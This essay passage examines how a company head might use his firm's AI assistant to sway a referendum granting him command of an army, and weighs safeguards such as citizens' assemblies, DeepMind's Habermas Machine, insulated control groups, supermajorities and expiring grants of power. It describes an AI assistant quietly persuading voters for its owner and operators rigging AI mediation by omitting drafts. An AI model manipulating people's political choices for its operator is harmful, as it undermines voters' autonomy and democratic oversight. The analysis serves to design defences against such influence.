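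Advisers could also give voters fewer facts and ask them more questions. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) tests an AI that helps people reflect on a policy before they discuss it in a group. Such an adviser has fewer opportunities to introduce one-sided facts, though its questions can also lead people.

### Citizens' assemblies before a vote

Ireland has also used groups of ordinary citizens to prepare referendums. A convention of 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair recommended same-sex marriage, and 62% of voters approved it in 2015. A later assembly of 99 citizens, chaired by a judge, recommended ending the constitutional ban on abortion, and 66% agreed in 2018. Voters don't always follow these bodies. In 2015 they rejected the convention's proposal to lower the minimum age for presidents. In 2024 they rejected two amendments on the family and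 care that grew out of another assembly, though the government had changed the assembly's wording.

Before the company head's referendum, an assembly could spend several weekends questioning him, his critics and the engineers who built the assistant, which few voters have time to do. It would also give other voters advice from people with nothing to gain.

The Irish record doesn't show how well assemblies represent the public. *Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance*, a study that used a related method in six countries, notes that Ireland's assemblies did not survey their members' attitudes at the start and that assemblies generally lack control groups. It cites research finding that Irish people who support and join assemblies tend to be politically active or unhappy with government policy. Even a perfectly random group of 99 could differ from the country by about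 ten points by chance alone, which is as large as the company head's margin. So an assembly is better suited to advising voters than to predicting their decision.

Whoever chooses an assembly's witnesses or writes its briefing papers can steer it. Members will go home between weekend sessions and ask AI assistants about the witnesses, and the answers can influence them too.

### The Habermas Machine

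Assemblies are slow and expensive, so researchers at Google DeepMind tried having an AI system, named after Jürgen Habermas, mediate instead. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of the system on 5,734 people in Britain.

Each member of a small group first writes a paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts possible group statements, for example 32 of them, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system counts these predicted rankings like ballots in a ranked-choice election and shows the group the winners. The members then rank those themselves and write criticisms, and the system drafts again. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

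More than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). Participants also rated the AI's statements clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided afterwards, and a virtual assembly that matched the British population gave similar results.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports no sign that biased statements pulled people's opinions along with them. This is reassuring if the operator is honest, but a dishonest operator could manipulate the process in other ways. Members can rank only the drafts they see, so the operator could exclude a position by leaving out its draft. The operator can also change how the system counts rankings, which the researchers present as an advantage because it could protect minorities.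 Even in the original tests, the machine gave minority opinions more than their proportional weight after the round of criticism.

Cheating would be hardest to notice in large groups. Nobody can easily check a statement meant to combine 1,000 opinions, and the model may have invented some of them. The 2026 paper suggests dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, merging the tables ten at a time, and then merging the ten results. People could inspect the statements at every stage. The researchers have tested groups of up to five.

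*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* discusses Volpe's argument that searching for consensus may conflict with the free discussion Habermas had in mind. In the Habermas Machine, participants never speak to one another. Searching for consensus also creates a more practical problem before a referendum, because voters need to hear the strongest case against the proposal, and a system that looks for wording everyone can accept will tend to soften that case.

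AI facilitation may also skew who takes part in a deliberation. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a separate study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it, and AI sceptics were especially reluctant. A panel with too few AI sceptics would be poorly suited to deciding whether the head of an AI company should command the army.

### Making defeat acceptable

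Some voters lose under any procedure, and political scientists call their acceptance of the result losers' consent. Fulay and colleagues tried to strengthen it by displaying other people's experiences and predicted votes, but their experiment is more troubling than its main result suggests.

To study how people respond to losing a vote, the researchers made sure that all 181 participants lost. They also chose which profiles each user of the display saw, so that the crowd matched the announced result. A supporter of a $30 minimum wage saw a crowd mostly against it, and an opponent saw one mostly in favour. People who saw the display trusted the outcome more (by 0.71 standard deviations) and reported understanding the decision better (by 0.77), but their opinions of the policies barely changed.

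The recordings in the display were genuine, and only the selection was rigged. One participant correctly suspected that the percentages weren't real, but then heard their own voice in the display and concluded that the profiles were genuine. One person who never saw the display correctly complained that the process was "rigged".

The researchers had a good reason to stage the results, because people look hardest at a procedure's fairness when they lose. But they also showed that a tool for making decisions feel legitimate works even when no majority made the decision. The company's head could manufacture acceptance among the 40% by showing each of them profiles of yes voters chosen to move them, even if all were real people telling the truth. An independent body would have to run any such tool, choose the profiles by lot and publish the full count beside them.

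Half the participants had first given a 45-minute interview to an AI about their lives and views. The display raised their trust less, which hints that they were more resistant to it. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people had invested more in the process and so took defeat harder. Several participants wanted a way to repeal the decision or vote again, which the tool didn't offer.

### Estimating the result without the assistant

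Suppose the vote has taken place and the company's head has won his 60%. A simple formula estimates what he would have won without the assistant:

support without the assistant = observed support − (share of voters reached × effect on each)

The assistant reached half the voters. Kalla's eight-week experiment provides a useful range for the effect, from 1 point for weeks of quiet influence to 21 points for one openly persuasive conversation. Subtracting the larger effect leaves 60 − (0.5 × 21) = 49.5%, a narrow defeat, while subtracting the smaller leaves 60 − (0.5 × 1) = 59.5%, a comfortable win.

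| Effect on each voter reached | 20% reached | 50% reached | 80% reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 59.8% | 59.5% | 59.2% |
| 10 points | 58.0% | 55.0% | 52.0% |
| 21 points | 55.8% | 49.5% | 43.2% |

If half the electorate has consulted the assistant, its effect on them has to exceed 20 points to change the winner. If 80% have consulted it, the threshold falls to 12.5 points, which is about the AI's average in the contest with the debaters. Reach therefore matters as much as persuasive skill, and a dominant company already has that reach.

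The formula assumes that the assistant moved all its users equally, but voters who were already certain to say yes could not move at all, and undecided voters may have moved a great deal. It also assumes that the effect didn't fade before polling day, although *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that only about two-fifths of it remained after a month. And it applies a figure for an economic policy to a vote on one man and an army. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on behaviour such as signing petitions, so the influence isn't confined to survey answers. But signing a petition takes little effort and doesn't commit anyone to a ruler. Fading and the difference in subject both suggest that 21 points is too high, so 49.5% is closer to a worst case than a best guess.

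### A group kept away from the assistant

An electoral authority could measure how an AI assistant affects voting intentions in a referendum, rather than rely on existing estimates. Months before the vote, it would recruit volunteers and choose half of them at random. The assistant would decline to discuss the referendum or its owner with that half, while the rest would use it as usual. Just before polling day, an independent pollster would ask all the volunteers how they intended to vote.

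The gap between the two halves would reflect both reach and effect, so nobody would need to guess either one. With 2,000 people in each half, the estimate would be accurate to within about three points, which is enough to detect a ten-point gap. Reliably detecting a half-point gap would take more than 150,000 people in each half, but a gap that small can't overturn a 60% result.

The method has limits:

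- People talk. A woman in the insulated half may hear the assistant's arguments from her husband, which would shrink the gap and make the assistant look weaker than it was.
- The company must not know who is in the group, or it could treat them differently. An outside auditor would have to run the filter.
- People can tell a pollster one thing and do another. The authority could instead silence the assistant on this subject in randomly chosen districts and compare the actual ballots, but neighbouring districts share workplaces and news.
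- To measure ten years of slow influence as well, the law would have to give a random share of customers a different assistant from the day the product launched.

The authority would also have to decide beforehand how to respond to a large gap between the insulated volunteers and other voters. Automatically holding a second vote, with the assistant not discussing the subject until then, makes more sense than letting 2,000 volunteers overrule millions of voters.

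### Delay and higher thresholds

A second vote gives influence time to fade. David Altman recommends a compulsory cooling-off period before votes on citizens' initiatives, with organized public debate during it. He cites Qatar as an example to avoid, where 90.6% of voters approved an end to legislative elections in November 2024, only weeks after the emir announced the referendum.

In the worst case, where true support is 49.5%, the company's head could still win a second vote held months later. If 40% of the assistant's effect survives for a month, a vote then would produce 53.7% support. A vote after five to ten months would produce about 51%, based on the longest follow-up, in which about 15% of the effect remained. Both figures assume that the assistant has stopped campaigning. If it has not, the delay gives it more time to influence voters.

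A supermajority requirement deals with the remainder. To be confident that most people would have voted yes without the assistant's influence, the threshold should be 50% plus the share of voters the assistant reached multiplied by its largest plausible effect. Here that is 60.5%, so the company's head would have fallen half a point short. If the assistant had reached everyone, the threshold would be 71%.

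The drawback of a supermajority rule is that it protects whatever already exists. That is reasonable when the proposal is to give a leader control of an army. It would make no sense in a later vote to remove him, because a manipulated 30% could keep him in office, so ending his power should never take more than a simple majority. The threshold should also be a share of votes cast, not of all eligible voters. In 1979, 51.6% of Scottish voters backed a devolved assembly, but they made up only 32.9% of the electorate and the law required 40%, so staying home had the same effect as voting no. The Venice Commission's 2007 code advised against requirements of this kind.

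### Expiry dates

A grant of power can also expire automatically. Since 1689 the British army has needed Parliament's consent to exist in peacetime, which Parliament long gave one year at a time. It must still pass a new Armed Forces Act every five years. An expiry date rightly puts the burden on the company's head, who would have to win a vote to stay. Under a right of recall, his opponents would have to organize the vote. By the time the grant expired, voters would also have watched him govern, so they could judge him by more than his own assistant's account.

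The obvious way for leaders to get around an expiry date on their power is to hold a vote on abolishing it. Vladimir Putin was due to leave the Russian presidency in 2024. In 2020 he put a long list of constitutional changes to a vote, including one that reset the count of his terms, and officially won 78% of the vote. A law could bar changes to the expiry date while the person it restrains holds office, but that person might ignore the law.

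British soldiers know that the law behind their orders would lapse if Parliament did not renew it. Automated weapons and an AI-run administration would keep operating after such a lapse unless their builders designed them to stop. An expiry date on the power of the company's head would therefore need technical enforcement, such as access codes that several other bodies must renew every few months.

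### Who appoints the referees

All of these procedures need somebody to audit the assistant, choose the witnesses, draw the insulated group and announce the result. David Altman wants a public body to act as the digital equivalent of an electoral commission. But governments can gain control over how electoral commissioners are chosen. In December 2023, India's parliament replaced the chief justice with a cabinet minister on the panel that selects election commissioners, which gave the government two of its three seats.

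When a ruler controls the election authorities, a transparent count can expose fraud without forcing him from power. In July 2024, Venezuela's electoral council declared President Nicolás Maduro re-elected but published no results by polling station. Tally sheets that the opposition collected from more than four-fifths of the voting machines showed its candidate winning by about two to one, but Maduro began a new term anyway. In Chile in 1988, by contrast, the opposition's count mattered because a member of the junta confirmed it.

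A country can make its referees harder to capture by appointing them before anybody asks for power, giving them terms that outlast the vote, and letting each side veto candidates. It can also reduce how much people have to trust the referees. If the company had to deposit every version of its assistant with several universities on release, a dishonest auditor's report would be easy to refute. CITP's audit required even less trust, since its volunteers asked the questions through their own accounts. These arrangements protect the first vote better than later ones, because once the company's head controls the administration, he controls the universities' budgets.

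### Whether the power must stay revocable

Locke thought the people had no right to give away certain powers. A modern defender of the company's head could reply that countries often make irreversible choices. A region that votes for independence can't expect to rejoin on demand, and few people think this makes the vote void.

The citizens of a newly independent country can still dismiss its government, but those who vote for lasting rule by one man give up the means of correcting that vote and every later one. Children too young to vote would also live under his rule. The 40% who voted against it have the strongest complaint, since people accept losing an election in large part because they might win the next one.

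Uncertainty about the assistant's influence strengthens the case against permanent decisions. The best available test would measure that influence only to within about three points and could not detect anything that happened before the test began. That may be good enough for a decision the country can reverse in four years, when it will have better evidence, but it is far from good enough for a permanent one. Even someone who rejects Locke's principle and thinks a fully informed people could bind itself forever would have no way to establish that this people was fully informed.

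A right to revoke also has to work in practice. Uruguay's generals could have ignored the vote they lost in 1980, because voters had no way to force them out. Before asking for power again, the company's head would have to hand command of the army to someone else, give up control of the assistant, and accept a fixed date after which the machines stop taking his orders.
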